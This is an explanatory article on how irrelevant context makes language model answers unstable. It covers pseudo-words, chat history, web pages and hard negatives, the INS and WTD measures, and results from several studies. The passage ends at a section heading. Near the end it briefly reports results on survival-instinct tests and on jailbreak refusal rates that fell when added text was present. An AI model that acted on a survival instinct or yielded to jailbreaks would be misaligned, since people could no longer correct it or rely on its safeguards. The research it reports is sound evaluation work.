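# What makes language model answers more or less robust to irrelevant context: context type, context length, test-time compute and training stage

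## What is irrelevant context, and when is an answer robust to it?

Irrelevant context is text in a language model's input that holds no information needed to answer the question. An answer is robust to it if the model is as likely to be right with the extra text as without it. Some answers are not robust even when the question is very easy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-5.4 to compute 22/2 + 9 and pick the result from ten options. Without added text, the model first chose the wrong option, 19, then worked through the sum, got 20 and switched to the correct option. With irrelevant text before the question, it again chose 19 first, but its working also gave 19, and it kept the wrong answer.

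The instructions were to give an option and a brief explanation, and gpt-5.4 had its reasoning switched off, so both responses named an option before doing any arithmetic. The grader counted each response's final option, so the two responses differ only in whether the working corrected the initial mistake. In the study's main set-up, the added text is made up of pseudo-words, which are random strings of three to eight letters such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk", and contains no numbers or sums to copy.

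One pair of responses cannot show that the added text caused the error, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

### How a model receives a question and produces an answer

The prompt is everything the model receives as input. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The standard added text in Zhang and colleagues' tests was 10,000 tokens long, or about 21,000 characters. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a claimed window of 128,000 tokens.

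In a chat, the prompt is a list of messages, usually a system message with standing instructions followed by the user's and assistant's turns in order. Chat history is a common source of irrelevant context because the software typically resends it with every new question. If a user asks about a tax form after ten exchanges about holiday plans, those exchanges are still in the input.

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, while at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 1, so a model has some probability of answering each question correctly. They estimated that probability without added text from 20 responses, and with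 added text from another 20 (two for each of ten texts). Responses can vary even at temperature zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used it wherever the model allowed and still saw differences between runs, which they attributed to sources such as arithmetic rounding and server load.

Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, which chain-of-thought prompting asks them to do. *Chain of Draft* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems, was 53.3% when it gave only an answer of about one token and 95.4% when it wrote a chain of thought of about 205 tokens. Reasoning models generate such steps before the visible answer, and an effort setting affects how many reasoning tokens they use. On one benchmark, gpt-5.4 averaged no reasoning tokens at "none", 129 at "low"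 and 486 at "high".

A model also changes as its developers train it, and the training has several stages:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text.
- Midtraining continues this on a smaller, selected mixture, for instance mathematics, code and question-and-answer material.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example requests paired with good responses.
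- Preference optimisation, here direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as passing an automatic check.

Zhang and colleagues drew their main results from four benchmarks. The table's description of GPQA follows *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025). The last column gives the accuracy of gpt-5.5 without reasoning or added text.

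| Benchmark | Content | Format | Questions used | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects | Multiple choice, up to ten options | 500 | 80.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice | 190 | 63.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields, text only | Open answer | 500 | 12.9% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | Open answer | 500 | 50.0% |

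### Unrelated text, similar text and false text

Researchers use "irrelevant context" to mean quite different things. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) criticizes earlier work for tending to treat all such text as one harmful category. Its experiments separate text on a related topic, text on an unrelated topic and random tokens.

Pseudo-words are about as unrelated to a question as text can be. A random web page is nearly as unrelated, although it may touch on the subject by chance. Here, a distractor is text that resembles the question or seems useful for answering it. (Many papers use "distractor" for any added text, so their "random distractors" are unrelated text.) One common kind is the hard negative, a term from research on document search for a passage that is on the right topic, and so likely to be returned by a search system, but does not contain the answer. *MUDDLE* (2026) compares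 hard negatives with random documents, and *Lost in the Noise* (2026) distinguishes random documents, random chats and hard negatives.

Establishing that similar text is irrelevant takes some care. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) used a second model to read every hard distractor and discard those that contained the answer in any wording. A passage that passes such a check can still carry a hint. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do*, the base model Llama-3.1-8B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. On its own, the sentence drew continuations such as "love" and "football". After a statement that the main language of Russia is Russian, the top continuations moved towards "Spanish". The statement about Russia does not contain the answer, but it shows that the answer should be a language.

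False text raises a different problem from irrelevant text. If a document in the prompt states that Napoli came second in a football group, a model that answers "Napoli" has followed its input, which is often what users want. Whether it should have done so depends on which source is more trustworthy. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, likewise distinguish their work from studies that put wrong answers into the prompt's examples. Irrelevant text gives the model no reason to change its answer. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as runner-up in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, then named Napoli when they added irrelevant text, none of which said that Napoli came second.

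The placement of irrelevant text matters as well as its content. Zhang and colleagues put the added text in a separate message before the question and left the question intact, so everything the model needed was together at the end of the prompt. Du and colleagues split each task into the evidence and the question, and inserted filler between the two. In their example, the prompt gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a request for x3. The model calculated that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later wrote that the value of x2 was unavailable. This kind of error could come from the filler or from the distance between the facts and the question, so Du and colleagues also ran a version with the filler before both. Results from split tasks are therefore not directly comparable with results from intact questions.

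### GSM-IC and the work that followed

Shi and colleagues produced the best-known early test, Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context (GSM-IC). They chose 100 problems from GSM8K and added one sentence to each, between the facts and the final question. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, and the answer is 24 with or without it. They used templates to vary whether the sentence was on the topic of the problem, whether it mentioned someone connected with the characters, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. This gave 58,052 problems, from which they used a sample of 4,000.

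With chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy on the altered problems was 63.1% when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. The model solved every altered version of 6.0% of the problems. The sample has about forty versions of each problem, and one wrong answer among them counts as a failure, so the 6.0% is not an ordinary accuracy.

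Shi and colleagues also found partial remedies. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 sampled solutions raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model could evidently solve nearly all of them, but not reliably in a single attempt.

The design made losses much easier to see than gains. Shi and colleagues selected problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and accuracy that starts at 95% can fall much further than it can rise. This does not explain the whole effect, because accuracy also fell from 44.0% to 29.0% with a simpler prompt that gave the model no worked example, even though it had ample room to improve.

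These figures describe models that are now several generations old. Later work changed both the tests and the models:

- *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) added clauses that look relevant but have no bearing on the answer. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on problems generated from templates and 63.1% with the extra clauses, so the weakness had outlived the models in the original study.
- *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) introduced FLenQA, a set of true-or-false reasoning tasks in which the length of the input, the background text and the spread of the key facts can all vary while the task stays the same.
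- Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control exactly what irrelevant material went in.

Reasoning models later did better on some of these tests. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning and o3-mini handled longer FLenQA inputs better than Phi-4 and GPT-4o did, and the position of the key facts did not affect their performance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 with the hardest GSM-IC sentences and found that accuracy did not decline as the models reasoned for longer. This result does not establish robustness, because it compares short reasoning with long reasoning rather than the altered problems with the originals.

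In their main test, Zhang and colleagues use meaningless text instead of distractors. They test recent models on benchmarks where most models' scores have room to rise as well as fall, and they track each question separately.

### Why the average can stay level while answers change

In that test, gpt-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four benchmarks, and gpt-5.4's by at most 2.1. From these averages alone, the added text seems to matter little.

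But gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 questions, and that added text lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 40% on ten of them and raises it from 40% to 90% on ten others. Average accuracy stays the same, although a fifth of the questions have shifted by 50 points each. The effect was smaller for gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Its average change was 0.0 points, while individual questions moved by an average of 4.3 points in either direction, after correcting for sampling randomness.

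Improvements from irrelevant context can seem as arbitrary as the errors it causes. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, gpt-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel. When irrelevant text preceded the question, it correctly chose E. The added text did not mention vowels or symmetry, so there is little reason to count the improvement as a benefit. Zhang and colleagues treat both improvements and declines as instability.

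A model's accuracy can be stable even when most of its answers are wrong. Irrelevant context had little effect on gpt-4.1's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly without that context, so its accuracy could not fall much.

Even evaluations designed to measure more than average accuracy can miss this kind of change. Rabanser and colleagues study AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. They score robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score would still be 1. Their separate consistency measure tracks individual tasks, but it compares repeated runs under identical conditions.

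The average may be good enough for choosing between models, but an agent that issues a refund or edits a file usually acts on one response. A better response to another customer doesn't help the one whose refund was wrong. Agents also routinely work with a lot of irrelevant text. For example, a coding agent reads long source files and logs before it changes a few lines. Zhang and colleagues tested standalone questions and did not measure how shifts at single steps add up over a long task, so the risk to agents is still an inference from their results. The inference is plausible because this variation adds to the inconsistency agents already show between runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents able to complete a task often failed it on another run. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful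 assistant when a person checks its output, but unacceptable when nobody does.

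## How is instability measured, and how large is it?

Zhang and colleagues measured instability by comparing a model's success rate with and without pseudo-words, question by question.

### The main experiment

To make the added text, they combined random letters into 10,000 pseudo-words, filtering out any English words. They then used these pseudo-words to compose ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. The model answered every question twice after each text and twenty times with no added text.

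The four benchmarks supplied 1,690 questions after Zhang and colleagues removed those with keywords that might trigger a provider's abuse filters, for example on biosafety or cybersecurity. This left 190 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. With 40 answers to each question, each model gave 67,600 responses, half of them to prompts with 10,000 extra tokens. Zhang and colleagues list the compute this requires as a problem for future work.

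The eight models tested were OpenAI's gpt-5.5, gpt-5.4, gpt-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the non-reasoning version of Grok-4.20, Mistral-Large-3 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, which still allows some reasoning. At "low", gpt-oss-120b averaged 160 reasoning tokens per question on MMLU-Pro.

Another language model graded the responses against the reference answers. Responses with no final answer, or with several, counted as wrong. The grading prompt did not contain the pseudo-words, so they could not mislead the grader directly.

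The success rate with added text is an average over ten strings of pseudo-words. If one string makes a model more likely to answer a question correctly and another makes it less likely, the effects partly cancel, and the question looks more stable than it would with either string alone. Two responses per string are too few to measure each string's effect separately. The results therefore describe the average effect of adding pseudo-words, and a particular string could have a larger effect.

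### From forty answers to two scores

The per-example change for question number i is a simple difference:

Δᵢ = (share of correct answers with added text) − (share of correct answers without it)

If a model is right in 18 of 20 attempts without the text and in 8 of 20 with it, the change in accuracy is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, a loss of 50 percentage points.

Instability (INS) is the average size of these changes over all N questions, whatever their direction:

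INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / N, where n = N

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) covers only the questions that suffered most. It takes the m lowest changes, where m is 10% of the questions, rounded up if necessary, and reverses the sign so that a loss becomes a positive number:

WTD = −(sum of the m lowest changes) / m

With 500 questions, m is 50. With the 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, it is 19.

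Suppose ten questions have accuracy changes of +0.6, +0.2, six zeros, −0.2 and −0.6. The changes add up to zero, so average accuracy stays the same. Their absolute values average 0.16, so INS is 16%. The worst 10% is the one question that lost 60 points, so WTD is 60%. If the two gains were zeros instead, average accuracy would fall by 8 points and INS would halve to 8%, but WTD would still be 60%.

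INS and the average change in accuracy together give the size of the average gain and the average loss, because INS is their sum and the change is the gain minus the loss. With pseudo-words as the irrelevant context, gpt-5.4 had an average change of −2.1 and an INS of 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, which implies losses of about 3.4 points and gains of about 1.3.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with the earlier idea of counting changed answers, or "flips", alongside accuracy. They introduced flips for compressed language models, which need less memory or computation than the originals. A compressed model can have the same accuracy as the original and still give different answers to many questions. However, a flip shows only that an answer changed, not how much its probability changed. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, the correct answer is still the most likely,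 so a comparison of most likely answers would find no flip, while INS would record a change of 30 points.

### How much of the change is chance?

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and the added text has no effect. Two sets of 20 responses, one with the text and one without, will still differ in success rate by about 13 percentage points on average. The average gap is about 5 points for a question the model gets right 95% of the time, and zero for one it always gets right.

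These chance differences largely cancel out in average accuracy, but not in INS, because INS ignores their direction. Adding more questions does not reduce the chance gap in INS. More responses per question do reduce it, but halving the gap takes four times as many.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this kind of variation prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. Zhang and colleagues corrected for prediction noise by simulating 1,000 experiments in which the added text had no effect. These simulations gave a noise floor for INS and WTD, which they subtracted from the observed scores. For data noise, they resampled the questions with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the scores each time to get a 95% confidence interval for each score.

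For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the correction removes about half of each raw score, which is the part that chance alone would have produced. Subtracting the noise floor of 2.2 points from the observed INS of 4.6 leaves an adjusted INS of 2.4. Subtracting the noise floor of 10.6 from the observed WTD of 20.6 leaves an adjusted WTD of 10.0.

Subtracting the whole noise floor from INS probably removes too much, so the adjusted INS is best read as a cautious estimate. Chance inflates the measured size of a change mainly when the true change is close to zero. If a model's true success rate falls from 90% to 40%, chance will make the measured drop larger than 50 points about as often as smaller, so there is little excess to subtract.

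WTD also tends to overstate losses, because some of the 50 questions with the largest measured losses are there partly through bad luck. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with a split-sample estimate. They randomly divided the responses to each question into two halves, used one half to choose the worst 10% of questions, and used the other to measure how much those questions had lost. Bad luck in the first half does not carry over to the second. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

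For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the split-sample WTD was 12.0 points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 18.4. The interval is wide but excludes zero, as do the intervals for all eight models on all four benchmarks, although the lower end for gpt-oss-120b on Humanity's Last Exam is only 0.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, the split-sample figure was between 2 and 5 points above the adjusted one for every model, so the main correction does not seem to overstate the losses. The split-sample figure may itself be too low, because selecting questions using only half the responses will miss some of those with the largest true losses.

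Noise can also hide a real effect. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests whether models change their answers when the answer labels appear in reverse order. To estimate the noise, the researchers ran the same prompt twice. With random sampling, six of ten models changed significantly more answers after the reversal than between identical runs. The other four had shown an order effect when sampling was off, so random variation apparently hid it.

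### Results for the eight models

The table gives adjusted scores for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | INS, MMLU-Pro | WTD, MMLU-Pro | INS, GPQA Diamond | WTD, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 5.9 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.5 was the steadiest of the eight models by both measures. Its accuracy still fell by an average of 10 points on its 50 worst-affected questions, even though its overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points. For gpt-5.4, the average drop on its own 50 worst-affected questions was 26.2 points, which could take a question from being answered correctly 90% of the time to about 64%.

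The newer gpt-5.5 was not steadier than gpt-5.4 on every benchmark. On SimpleQA Verified, its adjusted INS was 2.4 points, against 2.3 for gpt-5.4, and its adjusted WTD was 11.0 points, against 7.4. The split-sample estimate of WTD was also higher for gpt-5.5, at 14.1 points against 10.7, but the intervals overlap heavily. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was much less stable on short factual questions than on MMLU-Pro, with a split-sample WTD of 32.1 points against 20.6. A ranking of models by robustness on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

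Pseudo-words mostly harmed Mistral-Large-3 but often helped gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Mistral's worst-affected questions on MMLU-Pro lost nearly 50 of a possible 100 points, and its split-sample WTD on SimpleQA Verified was 58.0 points. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini's answers moved more than Mistral's on average, yet its worst-tail loss was less than half as large. Readers concerned mainly about new errors therefore need WTD as well as INS.

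Mistral and Gemini were unusually consistent when they received the same kind of prompt again. Their noise floors for INS on GPQA Diamond were the lowest of the eight models, at 2.6 and 2.8 points, which suggests that they got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But they also had the highest INS on that benchmark, before and after correction. Asking a model the same question several times, as Rabanser and colleagues did with agents, can therefore mislead us about how it will respond when the surrounding text changes.

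Low instability scores on very hard benchmarks need similar care. On Humanity's Last Exam, the adjusted INS of gpt-4.1 was only 1.0 point and its WTD 5.4. But its 3.8% accuracy without added text is equivalent to only 19 correct answers. Even if pseudo-words had made all of them wrong, the worst 50 questions could have lost at most 38 points on average. When accuracy is this close to its minimum, the test has little power to detect further harm, which is known as a floor effect. Instability can still be measurable on a hard benchmark, since the adjusted WTD of gpt-5.4 on the same questions was 18.8 points.

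Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to change. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that models become more consistent across different versions of a prompt as they master a task, and are reliable on easier, older tasks. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that is almost always right has few errors left to vary. Rewording a prompt is also a different test from adding unrelated text to it. The mistake by gpt-5.4 on 22/2 + 9 shows that a model can still get an easy question wrong, but one sum is not evidence against a general trend.

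### Different models, different questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text disturbs the same questions in different models by correlating the per-example changes of each pair of models. On MMLU-Pro, the mean correlation was 0.00, so on average one model's changes were no guide to another's. If the same questions had been disturbed in every model, developers could have looked for a fault in those questions.

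Sampling noise pulls correlations towards zero, so Zhang and colleagues also compared each model with itself. They split its responses into two halves, calculated the changes in each half, and correlated them. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.60 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.87 for Mistral-Large-3 and gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The affected questions are therefore largely the same when the experiment is repeated with the same model, but not when it is repeated with a different one. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22 despite the noise.

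The evidence is weaker on some other benchmarks. The average correlation between halves was 0.62 on GPQA Diamond, 0.60 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. It was only 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam. In those two cases, twenty responses a side are barely enough to identify which questions the text affected, so a low correlation with another model is weak evidence that the text affects the two models differently.

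Zhang and colleagues avoided sampling noise in tests of smaller open models from the Olmo, Qwen and Gemma families by reading the probability of the correct option letter directly, instead of estimating it from repeated answers. They used 500 questions from MMLU, the benchmark on which MMLU-Pro builds, and a shorter run of pseudo-words. The correlations between model families were still close to zero.

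A list of fragile questions compiled with one model is therefore of little use for another, although a model's own uncertainty about a question is some indication that the question is fragile. If two models seldom lose accuracy on the same questions, disagreement between their answers might expose some of the errors that irrelevant text causes. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and two models can also share errors unrelated to the added text.

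### What the wrong answers look like

Zhang and colleagues classified the errors on questions where performance changed a great deal between conditions. For each question, they sampled five pairs of responses, each with a correct response from the better condition and a wrong one from the worse condition, and had gpt-5.5, at high reasoning effort, categorize the wrong response. The table shows the four main categories with examples from gpt-5.4. A fifth category covered other and unclear cases.

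| Error type | What goes wrong | Example | When the error occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | The response answers a different question | Choosing Z when the question asks for a vowel | Without added text |
| Wrong fact | The response relies on a false claim | Naming Napoli instead of Liverpool as runner-up | With added text |
| Wrong rule | The method or an inference is unsound | Including overhead in a short-term minimum price | Without added text |
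| Wrong calculation | The method is right but its execution is not | Working out 11 + 9 as 19 | With added text |

In the pricing example, a manufacturer's saw has $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead, and the question asks for the lowest price that avoids a short-term loss. Without added text, gpt-5.4 added the two costs and answered $23. With the pseudo-words added, it gave the reference answer of $13, explaining that making one more saw does not change overhead in the short run.

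These are all ordinary mistakes. None of the four wrong responses repeats a pseudo-word or mentions the strange text, so a reader who saw only the answer could not tell that the prompt contained anything unusual. The categories do not explain how the text caused the mistakes. They also depend somewhat on their order, because the classifier had to choose the first one that fitted. For example, a response that misread the question and then miscalculated would count only as "wrong problem".

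### Limits of the study and related evidence

The study is a preprint, and no independent group appears to have repeated it yet. Its scores depend on a grading model and on the benchmarks' reference answers, both of which can be wrong. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that moves from the true answer to the listed one will appear to improve. INS would still measure the movement correctly, but WTD would not count the harm. Each test ended after one response, so the results do not show whether a model would identify its mistake if a user asked it to check.

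The closest independent results come from models that handle images as well as text. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models, eight of them designed specifically for this kind of decision, on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. Reordering the options changed 24.19% of the answers from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, but its accuracy fell by only 0.21 points because it gained almost as many correct answers as it lost. Adding irrelevant text, in the form of background items from unrelated test cases, changed about 11% of the models' answers on average and lowered every model's accuracy.

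In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four older models yes-or-no questions about images and added unrelated passages from Wikipedia. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the MME benchmark rose by 0.1 points, but 9.0% of its answers changed. With only two possible answers, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so about 4.5% of the answers became correct and about 4.5% became wrong. On the same benchmark, 20.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers changed and its accuracy fell by 10.6 points.

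In both studies the models gave their most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Wang and colleagues found that the changes leaned in one direction. After the irrelevant passage, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 7.9 points less often on MME, though its accuracy barely changed. INS and WTD cannot detect this shift, or a change from one wrong option to another, because they are based only on whether each answer is correct.

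## Which kinds of added text disturb answers most?

Pseudo-words are useful in experiments because they cannot contain a hint, but real prompts include ordinary language, such as web pages, old messages and search results. So Zhang and colleagues tested gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified with three more kinds of unrelated text added, and compared the effects.

### Four kinds of unrelated text

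| Type | Source | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-words | Random letters | 10,000 tokens | "cfkywa dhnypju" |
| Random tokens | The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b | 10,000 tokens | Word fragments from several languages, mixed with scraps of code |
| Random web pages | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text | 10,000 tokens | An article about crowdsourcing |
| Earlier turns | A conversation in which the model answers other questions from the same benchmark | 20 turns | Finding the mode of eight numbers |

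All four types of added text produced instability and worst-tail losses. Earlier turns gave the highest INS on both benchmarks. Pseudo-words gave the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro, at 26.2 points, but the lowest on SimpleQA Verified, at 7.4. So even for a single model, the type of text with the highest WTD depends on the benchmark.

On MMLU-Pro, earlier turns may have had a higher INS than pseudo-words because they improved more answers or because they slightly changed the results on more questions.

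Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier turns change answers most because their format is closest to the task. This is plausible, but earlier turns also differ from other added text because they contain the model's own replies, some of which are presumably wrong. The replies also set a pattern for answering, since each one in the published samples names an option and then explains it. Length probably doesn't explain the effect, at least on SimpleQA Verified, where twenty short factual questions with brief answers would total well under 10,000 tokens.

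### Do different texts disturb the same questions?

Zhang and colleagues correlated gpt-5.4's per-example changes in accuracy for each pair of text types. The mean correlation was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro (95% interval 0.28 to 0.46) and 0.24 on SimpleQA Verified (0.16 to 0.33). A question that lost accuracy after pseudo-words was therefore somewhat more likely to lose accuracy after web pages too. The same kind of correlation between different models was close to zero.

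The figure for SimpleQA Verified may overstate the overlap. When Zhang and colleagues split gpt-5.4's responses on that benchmark into halves, the changes after adding pseudo-words had a correlation of 0.44 between the halves. This implies that about 39% of the variation in the full results was due to chance, half of it from the responses without added text. If all four comparisons used the same 20 of those responses per question, an unrepresentative set would shift all four results in the same direction, which alone could produce a correlation of about 0.2. The equivalent correlation on MMLU-Pro is about 0.08, so most of the overlap there is probably real.

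Zhang and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.70, in a smaller open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They attribute the higher figure to the lack of sampling noise in that test, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason. A standard correction for noise would raise gpt-5.4's 0.37 on MMLU-Pro only to about 0.44, assuming that results for the other types of text were as repeatable as those for pseudo-words. The Olmo test also used an easier benchmark, added 1,000 tokens of text instead of 10,000, and required the model to name an option immediately.

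The high correlation in Olmo suggests that much of the disturbance comes from having any text at all before the question. The type of text matters more for gpt-5.4, so a developer who tests gpt-5.4 with pseudo-words will find some of the questions that web pages or old messages would disturb, but miss many others.

### NoisyBench

None of these texts was about the question that followed, except by chance. NoisyBench, the benchmark introduced in *Lost in the Noise*, compares unrelated text with distractors. It draws on eleven datasets in four groups:

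- Three datasets require the model to find answers in documents: SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique.
- Three test reasoning: BBEH-Mini, which is mainly logic, AIME25, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond.
- Three concern alignment. Two look for signs of self-awareness and a survival instinct, and BBQ tests for social bias.
- Two come from TauBench, in which an agent uses tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline.

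Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chats, and with a hard negative. The chats come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The hard negatives for the document datasets come from the original benchmarks. For the reasoning and alignment datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the question but should not help answer it. Most of the added texts are longer than 12,000 tokens, though those for AIME25 are much shorter.

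The researchers tested seven reasoning models. The table shows how far each model's average score fell, as a percentage of its average on the questions alone. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with hard negatives, a drop of 38.3%. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. The last column shows the fall for hard negatives using the ordinary average of the same eleven scores.

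| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Hard negatives, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% | −28.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% | −26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% | −24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% | −20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% | −36.3% |
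| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% | −35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% | −44.7% |

Hard negatives lowered every model's average the most, however one calculates it. The order of the other two types varied by model. Random chats hurt Gemini-2.5-Pro about twice as much as random documents did, but random documents hurt DeepSeek-R1-0528 more.

There are also exceptions on individual datasets. On AIME25, hard negatives, which are written to resemble the problem, lowered gpt-oss-120b's score the least. It scored 93.0 with no added text, 90.0 with hard negatives, 86.7 with random documents and 85.4 with random chats. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 66.7 to 39.9 with random documents, but only to 60.7 with hard negatives.

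### How large are the losses really?

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models", and the ICLR 2026 abstract repeats the figure. The 80% drop comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had by far the lowest average of the seven models even without added text. The largest drop for either Gemini model was less than half as big.

The harmonic mean also makes this fall look larger than an ordinary average would. For eleven scores x₁ to x₁₁, it is:

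11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate the sum in the harmonic mean's denominator. With hard negatives, the distilled model's score on the TauBench shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that one score accounts for 72% of the sum. Without this dataset, the harmonic mean falls by 51% instead of 80.6%. The ordinary average of all eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%. The two measures differ even more with random documents, where the harmonic mean falls by 64.2% and the ordinary average by about 25%.

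A 45% fall is still severe, but the harmonic mean can distort comparisons between types of text, because a few points' difference on one very hard dataset may decide which type looks worse. For the distilled model, random documents seem more than twice as harmful as random chats by the harmonic mean (64.2% against 29.2%), but almost equally harmful by the ordinary average (about 25% against 23%).

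The datasets also measure success in different ways, so the same loss of reliability can lower the score much more on one dataset than on another. Most use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k set to 8 where the original benchmark does not specify it. TauBench uses pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If added text lowered the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 50%, pass@8 would fall only from almost 100% to 99.6%, while pass^4 would fall from 66% to 6%.

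In the paper's results table, hard negatives lower BBQ scores from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. The paper cites these drops as evidence that random text can cause misalignment, but in the table the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with random chats.

Other alignment scores support a weaker version of the claim. On the survival-instinct test, gpt-oss-120b fell from 84.7 to 49.5 with random documents, and Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.4 to 53.7 with random chats. But DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100 both with and without random documents.

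In a separate test, unrelated text improved one model's safety results and worsened another's. The test used jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Adding random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%. Pseudo-words also affected models differently, mostly harming Mistral-Large-3 and often helping gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

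The researchers also gave the models tools such as a document retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores on questions without added text, but when any of the three kinds of text was added, the models scored lower with tools than without them. The researchers suggest that an agent tends to rely on whatever is in its context, and that an error from one step can carry over into the next.

### Is similarity what makes hard negatives harmful?

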